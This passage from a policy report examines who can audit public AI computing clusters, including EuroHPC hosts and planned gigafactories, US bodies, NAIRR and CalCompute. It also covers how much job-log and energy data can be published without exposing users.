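Domestic audits need more precision than treaty inspections. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and they accept that off-chip methods may miss a relatively small fraction of a cluster's use. A treaty inspector could therefore ignore 150,000 unexplained hours, but that is nearly four average Indian awards, and a public auditor would need job records that nobody has been able to edit to find out who received them.

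## Who has the power to audit, and how far it reaches

Job records that nobody can edit are useful only to someone with a right to see them. That right comes from a law or a contract and usually covers only some records. For example, a funder can have the right to inspect every invoice for a cluster but not the records of who used it.

### Four kinds of audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four different exercises.

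| Audit | Question | Who usually does it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Are the accounts correct and the payments legal? | An audit office or accounting firm | The end of the financial year |
| Performance | Did the public get what it paid for? | A national or EU audit office | The office's own plan, or a request from a legislature |
| Security | Do the protections work? | Specialist assessors or an agency's inspector general | A fixed cycle, a major change or an incident |
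| Usage | Did the right people use the computing time, for the purposes they declared? | The funder, or a firm that it appoints | A clause in the hosting agreement |

Suppose the director of the hypothetical cluster gives the 720,000-hour job to a friend's company free of charge. A financial auditor would probably notice nothing, because the electricity bill is genuine and no money is missing. A performance auditor might find that the machine was busy, and a security auditor might find that the friend had a valid account. Only a usage auditor would look for an application for the computing time and find that none existed.

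Financial audits happen every year even when no one suspects a problem, but a usage audit often depends on whether the funder thought to include it in the contract.

### What a host has to hand over

EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft for mid-range supercomputers, names the Greek research network GRNET as host and requires it to collect and store records of access time and resource use "in a traceable and auditable way". EuroHPC may audit the machine's allocation and use during the agreement or afterwards, with its own staff or an outside firm. If EuroHPC asks, the host must also set up an audit procedure for the computing time that EuroHPC manages. The procedure must cover user access and identification linked to any change to the system or its data, which would help show whether an administrator had altered something.

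By 31 March each year, the host gives EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report on the previous financial year, with data on how users spent their access time. The host must protect the audit data, restrict access to authorised staff and keep the data in a form that nobody can later disown. It must keep the data online for at least 90 days, and then offline for the length of the agreement or for as long as EuroHPC requires.

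If the financial year is the calendar year, a host that kept records online for only the minimum 90 days would have moved almost the entire year's records to the archive by the 31 March deadline. The archive should still hold them, but an auditor who wanted to follow up something odd in the report would have to wait for somebody to retrieve them.

EuroHPC can also visit the site, with at least seven days' notice. A week gives the operator enough time to delete job records, though not to hide a row of servers. The risk of deletion is another reason to keep a copy of the records at a different institution.

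#### What happens if the host refuses

A host that breaks the agreement first receives a formal notice and has ten days to respond. If it ignores that, it receives a second notice and another ten days. EuroHPC can then demand remedies, reduce its payments or recover money, in proportion to the breach. For serious or repeated delays it can also claim damages of

0.20 × cost of a computational hour × hours of delay,

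up to €1 million a year. The separate grant agreement defines the cost of a computational hour, and the definition matters a great deal. Suppose an audit report arrives 30 days late, which is 720 hours. If the cost refers to one node and is €5, the damages are €720. If it refers to the whole machine and is €2,000, they are €288,000. A host with something to hide would gladly pay the first amount.

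The draft dates from 2022 and concerns one class of machine. For the AI Factories, EuroHPC's Governing Board approved new model agreements in December 2024. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) requires new hosts to get the Board's prior approval for any deviation from the model, so a computing centre cannot negotiate a weaker audit clause without the Board's knowledge. Any omission in the model will also recur at every centre that signs it.

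### Who audits EuroHPC and its hosts

Several EU bodies can check a host or EuroHPC itself, each for a different reason.

The Governing Board, which receives the yearly reports, is separate from the host but part of the programme. It sets the rules for computing time and approves many of the awards, and some of the countries on it co-own the machines, so a report that embarrassed a host could also embarrass Board members.

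The European Commission's internal auditor has the same powers over EuroHPC as over the Commission's own departments. The auditor examines how an organisation manages its risks, for example whether its procedure for choosing reviewers prevents conflicts of interest, and reports to that organisation's management. Such an audit would be a good way to test the award process described earlier, but would not normally be used to find a hidden job on a machine in Spain.

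The European Court of Auditors is the EU's external auditor. The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) investigates fraud and corruption involving EU money. It can inspect a company's premises, but it cannot prosecute anyone, so it passes its findings to other authorities. Under the 2022 draft, both bodies and the Commission may carry out checks and audits at a host, within their legal powers. At an assumed market price of €2 an hour, the friend's 720,000 free hours are worth €1.44 million, which would give OLAF a good reason to look into the matter if someone reported it.

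#### What the Court of Auditors examines

The Court reports every year on EuroHPC and the EU's other joint undertakings, giving an opinion on whether each one's accounts are reliable and whether the underlying revenue and payments were legal and regular. Its observations on EuroHPC have covered matters suited to a financial audit, such as staffing, the pace of spending and partners' promised contributions. A clean opinion is evidence that EuroHPC paid the right amounts for its machines, but it doesn't show that the 145 million node-hours went to the right people.

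The Court could go further, because it also carries out performance audits. In a 2024 audit of the EU's AI policy, it criticised the Commission for not adequately tracking the results of its AI investments. That audit covered spending and coordination, and did not compare job records with applications. The Court could carry out a performance audit of EuroHPC's access time without a new law if it decided to assign staff to it.

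Outsiders will not automatically see what these auditors collect at a host. The 2022 draft makes documents from checks and audits confidential, so a journalist who wanted a yearly report would have to request it under the EU's law on access to documents.

### The yearly report from a gigafactory

At a gigafactory, the EU would be a customer or a minority owner, so its audit rights would be narrower. Under Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added to EuroHPC's rules in January 2026, the hosting agreement must set a yearly deadline of 31 January. By then the hosting entity has to send the Board "an audit report", together with the past financial year's usage data for "the Union access time".

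The 2022 draft for supercomputers called for data on "the use of access time", which ordinarily means everyone's access time. The gigafactory rule adds the word "Union", which limits the data to the Union's share. The phrase "an audit report" is less clear. It could mean a report on the whole facility, accompanied by data on the Union's part, or a report on the Union's part alone. Article 12b does not specify which, or who must write the report, so a hosting entity might be able to write its own.

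#### How much of the machine the duty covers

A gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators could supply 876 million accelerator-hours a year. In a hypothetical case, the Union pays for 17 per cent of the computing infrastructure, the most it is allowed to pay, the participating countries match this exactly, and access time is divided in proportion to funding.

| Whose time | Share | Accelerator-hours a year | Rule on reporting |
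|---|---|---|---|
| The Union | 17% | 149 million | Yearly data to the Governing Board |
| Participating countries | 17% | 149 million | Terms in each country's agreement with EuroHPC |
| The consortium | 66% | 578 million | No yearly usage data required by Article 12b |

Each contributing country must sign an agreement with EuroHPC that includes audit and reporting requirements. These requirements could be as strict as the Union's or much looser. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021), EuroHPC's founding law, encourages countries to synchronise their reporting and audits with EuroHPC's. If they don't, an auditor might have to combine three or four reports in different formats to describe a third of the machine.

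The consortium's actual share will probably be larger than 66 per cent. The EU could have paid for and owned part of the computers, but EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) commits it to buying computing time instead. For the first phase of a large gigafactory, which needs at least 40,000 accelerators, the EU will pay €200 million or 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, whichever is lower. The €200 million limit applies when the infrastructure costs more than about €1.18 billion, so if it costs €2 billion, the EU's contribution equals 10 per cent of the cost.

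Even 10 per cent of the cost may not buy 10 per cent of the time. The price of an hour also has to pay for the building, electricity, staff and profit. Suppose the consortium needs €3 billion in revenue over five years and charges everyone the same price for an hour. The EU's €200 million then buys

200 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 6.7 per cent of the time.

If the countries contribute the same amount, the public share is 13.3 per cent, which leaves almost 87 per cent of the machine outside it. The generous discounts sought in the tender would increase the public share, and countries may buy extra time under the EU's state aid rules. Still, the purchase model caps the Union's share of the machine at 17 per cent, and the actual share might be well below that.

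EuroHPC might also no longer exist when the report on the contract's last months is due. The contract should last six and a half years, so one signed in March 2027 would run until September 2033. The report would be due on 31 January 2034, but EuroHPC's founding law lets it operate only until 31 December 2033. The tender anticipates a successor, which the EU has yet to create.

### The public governance body

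Every gigafactory must also have a public governance body, made up of representatives of the Commission and the countries that fund it. The consortium needs its approval in advance for three things:

- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
- substantial changes to the gigafactory's legal and financial structure or control that affect the Union's or the countries' interests, such as a new ultimate owner;
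- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

These are powers to refuse approval, and they can be used only if the consortium asks for it. The consortium that wants to sign an access agreement will normally be the one that first decides whether it "might raise concerns". To check those decisions, an auditor would need the agreements that the consortium did not send for approval as well as those it did.

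Under the tender, the body will also regularly monitor the types of users and how the gigafactory screens them, and it may suggest further measures but not order them. Article 12b protects the consortium's management and operational autonomy, so the body would need a basis in the contract to read job records. The hosting agreement could include one, because it must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the Union. But that scrutiny is meant to protect the Union's strategic interests and security, and an award to a director's friend in Lisbon would be unlikely to threaten either.

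EuroHPC's Governing Board makes decisions about the governance body, which need 75 per cent of all votes. Each country's votes are proportional to the money it has committed to the gigafactory in question. If the Union has half the votes, as it does for the Board's other gigafactory decisions, and one country supplies all the national money, neither can pass a decision without the other.

A country could have a conflict of interest if it is part of the consortium it helps to oversee. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, Spain's bid comes from a consortium of the national government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. If it wins, the Spanish state would help run the gigafactory and also have a seat on the body that oversees it. Multiverse, which has already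 used EuroHPC's machines for its AI work, could be both an operator and a user. Article 12b requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a consortium includes suppliers of technology infrastructure, but an AI developer that only wants to use the machine may not count as a supplier.

### Global anchor customers

A gigafactory needs large customers to cover its costs, and the tender allows these "anchor customers" to include global cloud companies. They may run their own part of the gigafactory, and their services may be exempt from the rules that keep the rest under European control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the companies big enough to cover a gigafactory's costs are probably the ones Europe wants to depend on less.

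An auditor may need records that are kept outside the EU. The tender requires the gigafactory to keep its logs, metadata and telemetry in the EU and subject to the law of a member state, which is very useful to an auditor, but this data-residency rule does not cover anchor customers' own services. Suppose an American cloud company is an anchor customer that rents 20,000 accelerators and resells them to 5,000 customers. The gigafactory's records might list only the cloud company, and the cloud company's list of the 5,000 could be on a server in the United States.

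EuroHPC JU applies the tender's duty to supervise and screen these end users to the entire gigafactory "without exception", explicitly including capacity that anchor customers manage or resell. The screening duty therefore covers the whole machine, while the yearly duty to provide usage data covers at most 17 per cent of it. To screen end users, the consortium will need a steady supply of information from its anchor customers. Once it has that information, reporting totals for the whole machine should take little extra work.

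### Should privately funded capacity carry public audit duties?

The consortium's investors could reply that the public should not be able to audit most of the gigafactory. On their view, a ministry that books 17 per cent of a hotel's rooms may check that its staff slept there, but may not read the register for the other guests. The tender partly supports this view, since it describes gigafactories as "predominantly industrial, market-driven" and limits the public authorities to the role of strategic anchor customer. Heavy audit duties might also drive away the commercial customers whose payments keep the gigafactory open.

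This is a good argument against giving an EU auditor every customer's job records. It is less convincing as a reason to report nothing about the other 66 per cent. The service the EU is buying has to match what the consortium offers its commercial customers. If university jobs wait nine days in the queue, nobody can tell whether that breaks the contract without knowing how long the commercial jobs waited. The public's promise to buy also helped the consortium finance the cluster.

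A sensible compromise would be to publish yearly totals for the whole machine by type of customer, along with waiting times, after an independent auditor has compared the figures with the job records. This would not reveal any customer's name or model. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six private AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They agreed under voluntary commitments to the White House, whereas a EuroHPC host cannot decline a visit from the Court of Auditors.

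### Where the tender stands

No consortium has won yet. EuroHPC JU (2026) is looking for four medium-sized and three large gigafactories. It originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 and planned to choose the winners in early 2027. On 5 November, it extended the deadline for the medium-sized ones to 4 February 2027 so that countries could complete their budget procedures. The deadline for the large ones was 3 December, but El Derecho reports a further extension to 30 December.

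Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the November delay "very regrettable" but said countries had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She hoped the projects could start within a year. Since a winner then has up to 18 months to get its first computers running, the first yearly report on a gigafactory's use may not arrive until January 2029 or 2030.

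EuroHPC now has limited room to strengthen the audit terms, because bidders accept the tender's model contract when they submit a bid. Bidders can still offer more than the minimum, and EuroHPC will consider their plans for user screening and public oversight when it scores the bids. In the second phase, the medium-sized gigafactories must grow to at least 75,000 accelerators and the large ones to 100,000. This expansion needs new contracts and money from the EU's next long-term budget. Those contracts would be a natural place to ask for usage data on the whole machine. EuroHPC will also carry out a technical audit before it accepts the expansion. That audit should establish the number of accelerators, which an auditor needs for compute accounting.

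### American audits of public supercomputers

The United States has no single contract like EuroHPC's, but its auditors have broad powers to examine federal spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, often at a committee's request. Each large agency also has an inspector general, independent of its managers, who investigates fraud and waste.

The GAO has examined how laboratories use their supercomputers. In 1998 it reported that the Department of Energy had used only about three-fifths of its supercomputing capacity the year before, and criticised how the department justified buying more. The finding concerned how busy the machines were and did not address whether the right people were using them. A 2021 GAO audit examined the national strategy for high-performance computing and called for better progress reports and a more detailed plan.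 Job records would have been of little help in that audit because it dealt with planning.

Inspectors general spend much of their time reviewing costs, for instance checking whether a university charged a professor's travel to the wrong grant. They or outside auditors also evaluate every agency's information security once a year. A financial or security audit of a laboratory's cluster is therefore fairly likely, but an audit of how the cluster is used depends on somebody asking for one.

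Under the general rules for federal grants, the funding agency, its inspector general and the GAO may see any records pertinent to an award. The recipient must usually keep them for three years after its final financial report. If a grant paid for an entire university cluster, the job records are surely pertinent. If it paid for a tenth of one, the university could argue that records from the other nine-tenths are not, and the auditor would have much the same problem as at a gigafactory.

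This right also lasts longer than some of the evidence. OMB's logging rules require federal agencies to keep logs for at least a year, but those rules don't cover many university clusters. A university might delete its login records after six months because it considers them technical data rather than grant records. A funder can prevent this by listing in the grant which records the recipient must keep.

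### Two designs that are not settled

Two American projects could still build auditing in from the start.

#### NAIRR

Before the NAIRR pilot began, a task force requested by Congress worked out how a permanent resource should operate. Its final report, in January 2023, proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Under its plan, a steering committee of federal agencies would set the direction, the National Science Foundation would manage the programme through a dedicated office, and a separate organisation would run it day to day. Boards of outside experts would advise on science, technology and ethics, and an independent evaluator would assess the results.

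The design clearly helps auditing, because the organisation that runs the resource would not also evaluate its performance. But an evaluator and an auditor do different jobs. An evaluator might use surveys and publication counts to judge whether NAIRR helped smaller colleges do AI research. An auditor would take 50 awards and check what ran under each. For that, the operating organisation would need a right to the job records of every company and laboratory that supplies computing time, and it would have to obtain that right in each supplier's contract.

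The task force could only make recommendations, and the pilot went ahead with a looser structure. In September 2025 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for an operations centre to take NAIRR beyond the pilot. The centre could collect usage data from all the suppliers in one format, so nobody would need to ask each supplier separately. If it also chose the projects, it should not be the only body to check them.

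#### CalCompute

California is still designing its cluster, CalCompute. A state law of September 2025, which also sets safety rules for developers of large AI models, provides for a 14-member consortium to do this work. Its members come from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and the technology field. They must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, recommending how to govern and run the cluster and how to decide which users and projects to support.

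Under the law, the cluster should be housed within the University of California if possible. This would give it an experienced outside auditor, because California's State Auditor can examine the university at the legislature's request. However, the university once interfered with such an audit. In 2017 the State Auditor found that the university president's office had reviewed campuses' answers to a confidential survey before they went to the auditors, and that some campuses had changed their answers as a result. California then made such interference an offence.

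A cluster's job records would be harder to alter afterwards than survey answers if the auditor received them directly. The consortium could recommend that CalCompute send a copy of every job record to the State Auditor, or to another body outside the university, as soon as the scheduler writes it. It could also recommend that the State Auditor check a sample of awards each year without waiting for a request. Both measures would cost very little to add before the cluster is built, and no host, investor or anchor customer is yet in a position to object.

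## What can be published without exposing users

Even if California's State Auditor received every job record from CalCompute, someone would still have to decide what to publish. That decision depends on what a record would reveal about the person or company that ran the job.

### What users stand to lose

The record of the 720,000-hour job contains no description of the model, but a competitor could learn a good deal from it. Training a language model takes roughly

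FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The estimate for this job was 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company later announces a model with 20 billion parameters, the competitor can calculate that it processed about

1.04 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8.7 × 10¹² tokens,

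or 8.7 trillion. The answer would be 6.5 trillion at 30 per cent utilisation and 10.8 trillion at 50 per cent. Even with that uncertainty, the competitor learns whether the company trained on about 1 trillion tokens or 10 trillion, which it may have wanted to keep to itself.

Other fields can reveal just as much. A long run that ends on 1 July suggests a product launch in the autumn, and one that stops in its second week and starts again suggests trouble. A working directory's path may include the name of a data supplier. For a doctoral student, the main danger is the project description, because a larger group could read the idea and publish first. Job times linked to a name are also personal data, and over a year they show who works at night and who was away in August.

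Companies that run their own clusters have more to hide than public operators do. *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, by Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, explains that when Google released 29 days of job data from one cluster in 2011, it worried that the data might reveal unannounced products or the total size of its computing fleet. It also worried that a hostile competitor who knew which components Google had committed to buying could bid up their price. Few of these worries apply to a public cluster, whose operator usually announces the number and type of its accelerators in a press release.

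Reiss and colleagues also observe that users of research supercomputers generally feel no need to hide what programs they run. That may still be true of most physicists, but a start-up training a commercial model on the same machine may well be less willing to reveal its programs.

### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. For more than forty years, courts usually decided whether information a company had to submit was confidential based on the harm that disclosing it would do, especially to the company's competitive position.

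The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked how much money each shop took in food stamps, a federal benefit for people on low incomes. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the government released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. A lower court ordered the government to release the amounts too, because it found the evidence of harm speculative. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Several courts have since decided that it isn't, according to CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

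A request for the hours that each company used on a public cluster would resemble the newspaper's request. In both cases, the public may know which businesses benefit from public money, and the dispute is about the amounts. A company that never discloses its computing use would have a good argument for secrecy under the 2019 test, even if it could not show that disclosure would harm it. In 2016, Congress barred agencies from withholding a record unless they foresee some harm from releasing it, but courts have disagreed about what this means for Exemption 4.

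The exemption protects information that the government *obtained* from someone. A company's project plan clearly qualifies, but a job record may not, because the operator's own scheduler writes it. A court might order the record's release, or it might decide that the record reveals too much of what the company submitted in confidence.

Where Exemption 4 applies, the Trade Secrets Act bars an agency from releasing the information even if it wants to, as Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* explains. But according to the Department of Justice, information loses its confidential character if the agency told people before they submitted it that it would be published. An operator could therefore state in its call for applications that it will publish how many computing hours each project uses, and companies that object can buy computing time elsewhere.

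European and British law put more weight on harm and on the public interest.

| Law | Main test for commercial information | Can the public interest outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| US FOIA, Exemption 4 | Does the owner customarily keep it private? | The exemption has no such test |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001, Article 4 | Would disclosure undermine someone's commercial interests? | Yes, if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure |
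| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 43 | Is it a trade secret, or would disclosure be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests? | Yes, unless the interest in secrecy is stronger |

Under the EU regulation, a person who requests a document normally has to identify an overriding public interest in releasing it, and a general appeal to transparency is rarely enough. Article 4 also protects the purpose of audits, so EuroHPC might refuse to release a host's yearly report during an audit. The public interest can outweigh that protection too, but not the protection of personal privacy. The regulation covers only documents that EU bodies hold, so a request for job records that never left a computing centre in Spain would fall under Spanish law.

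Britain's test is more favourable to the person asking, because the authority must release the information if the arguments on each side are equally strong. The Act applies to universities, including Bristol, but has a separate exemption, section 22A, for ongoing research whose results somebody intends to publish, which would help the doctoral student.

No well-known ruling applies any of these laws to the job records of a public supercomputer. The closest American dispute may be over how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles. When The Oregonian asked the city for the figures, the city sued to withhold them as a trade secret, but it gave up in December 2022 and released them. Because the parties settled, the case did not decide whether a data centre's consumption can be a trade secret.

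### What centres already release

Several public centres publish records of individual jobs without waiting for a request, mainly so that researchers can test scheduling methods on real data. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) covers a year of work at a French national centre for particle physics and astrophysics. *M100 ExaData* (Borghesi, Di Santi and colleagues, 2023) contains data from Marconi100, a supercomputer at Cineca in Italy, and *F-DATA* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2024) contains data from Japan's Fugaku. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American energy laboratory, has published records from its retired Eagle machine.

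| Dataset | Coverage | Published | Removed or disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| French centre | 44.7 million jobs, 2024 | Times, processors, GPUs, memory, outcome | Code numbers replace users, groups and machines |
| M100 ExaData | 31 months, 2020 to 2022 | Job times and resources, power, temperatures | Random integers replace job, user and node identifiers; most data from the administrators' alarm system is gone |
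| F-DATA | About 24 million jobs, 2021 to 2024 | Duration, power, exit code, floating-point operations | Sensitive fields appear only in anonymised or encoded form |
| MIT Supercloud | Over 500,000 jobs | Most scheduler fields, GPU readings ten times a second | No job names or working directories; hashes replace job and user identifiers |
| Eagle | About 13.8 million jobs, 2019 to 2024 | 62 variables, including energy use | Hashes replace user, account and job name |

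These releases are much more detailed than the yearly totals that many operators publish. They show, for example, that users of the main part of the French cluster reserved 69 per cent of the available processor time but used 41 per cent. Cochard and Simon also give the year's capacity (about 179 million processor-hours) and the four days of maintenance, so a reader could attempt a simple version of compute accounting.

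The datasets are much less useful for checking whether users deserved their computing time. An outsider can see that "account035" submitted 35.7 per cent of the French jobs but cannot connect it to an application or an award. For the Italian release, Borghesi and colleagues dropped nearly all the data related to system administrators' comments because it was almost impossible to anonymise completely. These comments are among the evidence an auditor would want most, since they might explain why a node was out of service and so help to test whether an operator had inflated its maintenance hours.

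### How outsiders could identify users anyway

Replacing a name with a code number does little to protect a user whose activity stands out. In the French data, one person, "user0137", submitted 27.9 per cent of all jobs, or about 12.5 million. Many colleagues could probably guess who that is, and they would then have the times, sizes and failures of that person's jobs for a year.

When Oak Ridge released two years of hourly observations from the login nodes of its Summit supercomputer, it replaced each identifier with its own substitute, used throughout, and kept a key linking the substitutes to the real names (Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues, *Pseudonymization at Scale*, 2022). Staff could use the key to trace a finding back to a user or project. Under European data protection law, such records would still be personal data for the centre that holds the key.

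Replacing usernames with consistent substitutes still leaves clues to who the users are. Maheshwari and colleagues imagine a user called Joseph Smith who names a folder "joe". The software replaces his username, "joesmith", but the folder name may remain in a file path, and someone who knows a little about the project could use it to identify him. Replacing every "joe" would not work, because that is also the name of a text editor in the dataset.

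Maheshwari and colleagues collected their data with commands available to every Summit user. People with an account can therefore often see more about one another than the public can. Slurm can hide users' jobs from each other if the site turns that setting on. A start-up that wants to keep its plans from a competitor on the same machine should ask whether that setting is on before it worries about published datasets.

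Hashed usernames need the same protection against guessing as hashed job records. Samsi and colleagues added a secret string before hashing, and Google used secret keys. Hashes protected this way can still be informative. The National Laboratory of the Rockies hashes the submission scripts from Kestrel, another of its machines. Identical scripts should give identical hashes, so an outsider could see that two jobs used the same script without reading it.

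Timing can also identify users. Reiss and colleagues note that somebody could recognise Google's email service in anonymous data if a burst of failures coincided with a publicised outage. A company using a public cluster might say in a blog post that it trained its model on 1,000 GPUs throughout June. The invented cluster would probably run only one job that month matching this description. Moving all the dates by a secret number of days would not help much, since weekends, holidays and announced maintenance would reveal the shift.

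Detailed telemetry also reveals what kind of work ran, as the classifiers described earlier showed. Samsi and colleagues even hope researchers will find ways to recognise similar workloads in anonymised data. They require everyone who downloads their data to accept a data use agreement, but it restrains competitors less than it does honest researchers.

In F-DATA, a language model instead converts sensitive text into lists of numbers that keep some of its meaning. Antici and colleagues (2025) describe this encoding as irreversible, but an outsider may not need to reverse it. They could use the same model to encode a guess such as "legal model Portuguese" and look for jobs with similar numbers. Whether this would work in practice depends on how much detail the encoding keeps.

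These are all ways someone could identify a user, and none is a documented case of harm. However, a company that recognised itself in a public dataset would have little reason to say so. Reiss and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a dataset is completely free of sensitive information. This is a reason to publish less detail about commercial projects than about physics projects.

#### When totals give users away

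Publishing only totals reduces the risk of exposing users but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose only two Portuguese companies used the cluster in June, one for 720,000 accelerator-hours and the other for 10,000. If the operator reports the total of 730,000 for Portuguese companies, the smaller user can subtract its own hours to get its competitor's exact usage. Statistical offices withhold a total when one contributor dominates it, or merge it with other totals. A cluster operator could do the same, for example by reporting one figure for companies from several countries.

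Differential privacy, a method that adds a controlled amount of random noise to totals, can hide whether a particular record is in the data. It is less helpful to companies because, as Reiss and colleagues point out, it is designed to preserve the overall totals, which a company may want to hide.

### The dispute over energy figures

Publishing a cluster's yearly electricity use would reveal almost nothing about individual users. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to publish their energy use, water use and other figures every year, except where the law protects business secrets. The invented cluster would be far above this threshold, since its accelerators alone draw about 3 megawatts when busy. But a 2024 regulation, which created a European database for these figures, requires the Commission and national governments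 to keep each site's figures confidential and publish only combined ones.

Data-centre companies argue that a site's electricity use could show competitors its capacity and how busy it is. Critics reply that the directive made secrecy the exception, whereas the regulation treats every site's figures as commercially sensitive without requiring evidence. They also cite the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement that gives the public a right to environmental information.

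The companies' argument is weak for a public cluster. If its accelerators were busy all year, they would use about

5,000 × 0.6 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 26 million kilowatt-hours.

A competitor could use this total to estimate how many accelerators a secret facility had, but a public cluster advertises that number. The total also combines the work of hundreds or thousands of users. The confidentiality rule binds the Commission and governments, so it does not stop an operator from publishing its own figures, and a funder can require the operator to publish them.

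The case for secrecy is stronger where one customer fills a whole building, as an anchor customer might at a gigafactory. Daily energy readings could show when a long training run began and ended. A yearly figure would reveal much less and still let the public see whether the site used as much energy as its owners had promised.

### A public job log for private data

Health records are more sensitive than almost anything on an AI cluster, and yet a system for analysing them has an unusually open job log. OpenSAFELY lets researchers study the records of NHS patients in England without ever seeing them. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) describes the procedure:

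1. Researchers write and test their code on dummy data, which is invented.
2. They publish the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, with information about the project.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records inside a secure environment.
4. A public dashboard shows each action, what it does, who requested it and when.
5. The researchers see summary results, mostly tables and graphs.

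OpenSAFELY code can be published without a check for confidential information because nobody sees real patient records while writing it, according to the Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024). Changes to a study's methods are also visible online, so outsiders can check whether researchers kept to their plan, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice's notice to patients, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*. The notice says the current pilot service runs until March 2027.

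The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the campaign group MedConfidential had objected to earlier schemes for analysing family doctors' records on a national scale. OpenSAFELY reports that all three wrote to the government in support of its own scheme. The public log was probably not the only reason, since it matters at least as much to patients that researchers cannot access the records directly. But the letters suggest that a system can protect privacy strictly and still account publicly for how it is used.

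#### What would carry over to AI training

An AI cluster could copy the dashboard fairly easily for academic projects, since the scheduler already records who ran what and when. Projects that have promised to release an open model could also publish their training code in advance, and would lose little because they intend to share the results anyway.

A commercial project's code may itself be the trade secret. The company could publish a hash of the code before the job runs and give the code itself to an auditor. Anyone could later confirm that the code the company released, or the auditor examined, matched the hash. Proving that the job ran this code would still require attestation or a partial re-run.

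Dummy data works less well for AI. It can show that a training program runs without crashing, but not whether the resulting model will be good. Researchers learn that from real data, and may change their program ten times a day in response to the results. They could publish every version automatically, but few outsiders would read them.

The hardest part of OpenSAFELY's approach for an AI cluster to copy is the release of results. A person checking a table of hospital admissions can see that one row describes only two patients. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will reproduce passages from its training data in response to certain questions. A cluster that trained a model on patients' records could publish the code and the job log, as OpenSAFELY does, but it might have to keep the model as closed as the data.

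### One job and three readers

Deciding how much to publish, and when, is easier one record at a time. The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the 720,000-hour job, assuming it was a commercial project. "At once" means as soon as the scheduler writes the entry.

| Field | Public | Funder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ID (730214) | Never | On request | At once |
| User (mferreira) | Never | List of team members, at the award | At once, with the real name |
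| Account (legal-pt) | Company, project title and hours awarded, at the award | At the award | At once |
| Job name (finetune_03) | Never | Never | At once |
| Submit, start and end | Average waiting times by type of user, every quarter | The same | At once |
| Resources (1,000 GPUs) | The project's total hours, a year after it ends | The project's hours, every month | At once |
| Node list | Never | Never | At once |
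| State (COMPLETED) | Failure rate for the whole cluster, every year | The project's failed hours, every quarter | At once |
| Working directory | Never | Never | At once, but the files only for a stated reason |

The public would never see individual jobs under this arrangement, but it could still catch some abuses. If the director had given 720,000 hours to a friend's company without an application, the list of hours used would eventually show those hours with no matching entry in the list of awards, and the funder could notice within a month.

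A delay of one year should be enough in most cases, because AI models age quickly and few competitors will care how much computing went into last year's models. The delay gives only partial protection, however, because the awarded hours are public from the start and a competitor can put them into the formula above to get an upper limit on the computing used. EuroHPC already publishes awarded hours for some companies, so this disclosure evidently doesn't drive every company away.

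The funder gets monthly totals rather than job records because totals are all it needs. This also limits what somebody could obtain from the funder through an information request, and what a ministry that supports several competing companies might accidentally disclose.

An auditor sees nearly everything, but needs a reason to open users' files. RIKEN R-CCS, the centre that runs Fugaku, already applies a similar rule to its own staff. Under its guidelines (RIKEN R-CCS, 2021), staff open users' files only to fix or improve the system, and they check with the user first. They do not open files with genomic or other personal information. The centre also deletes files that remain a month after a user's allotted time ends, so an auditor with a good reason to open them would have to do so before then.

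#### When the auditor sees more than the public

Even an auditor with excellent access may be unable to show the public why its conclusions are right. Suppose it concludes that the company behind the 720,000-hour job trained a much larger model than its application described. The evidence is in the training code and the checkpoints, and the company removes most of it from the public version of the report because it could help competitors.

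Readers would know the conclusion but would have to trust the auditor's judgement of the evidence. This is still much better than relying only on the company's word, since the company would be very unlikely to report the larger model itself.

Users and the operator of a public cluster could propose redactions, but the funder or an independent official should decide on them, not the company under examination. The auditor should then describe in general terms what was removed and say whether any conclusion depends on it. A company that wants its hours kept secret for longer than a year should have to give a reason, and the auditor can publish how many companies asked and how many succeeded.

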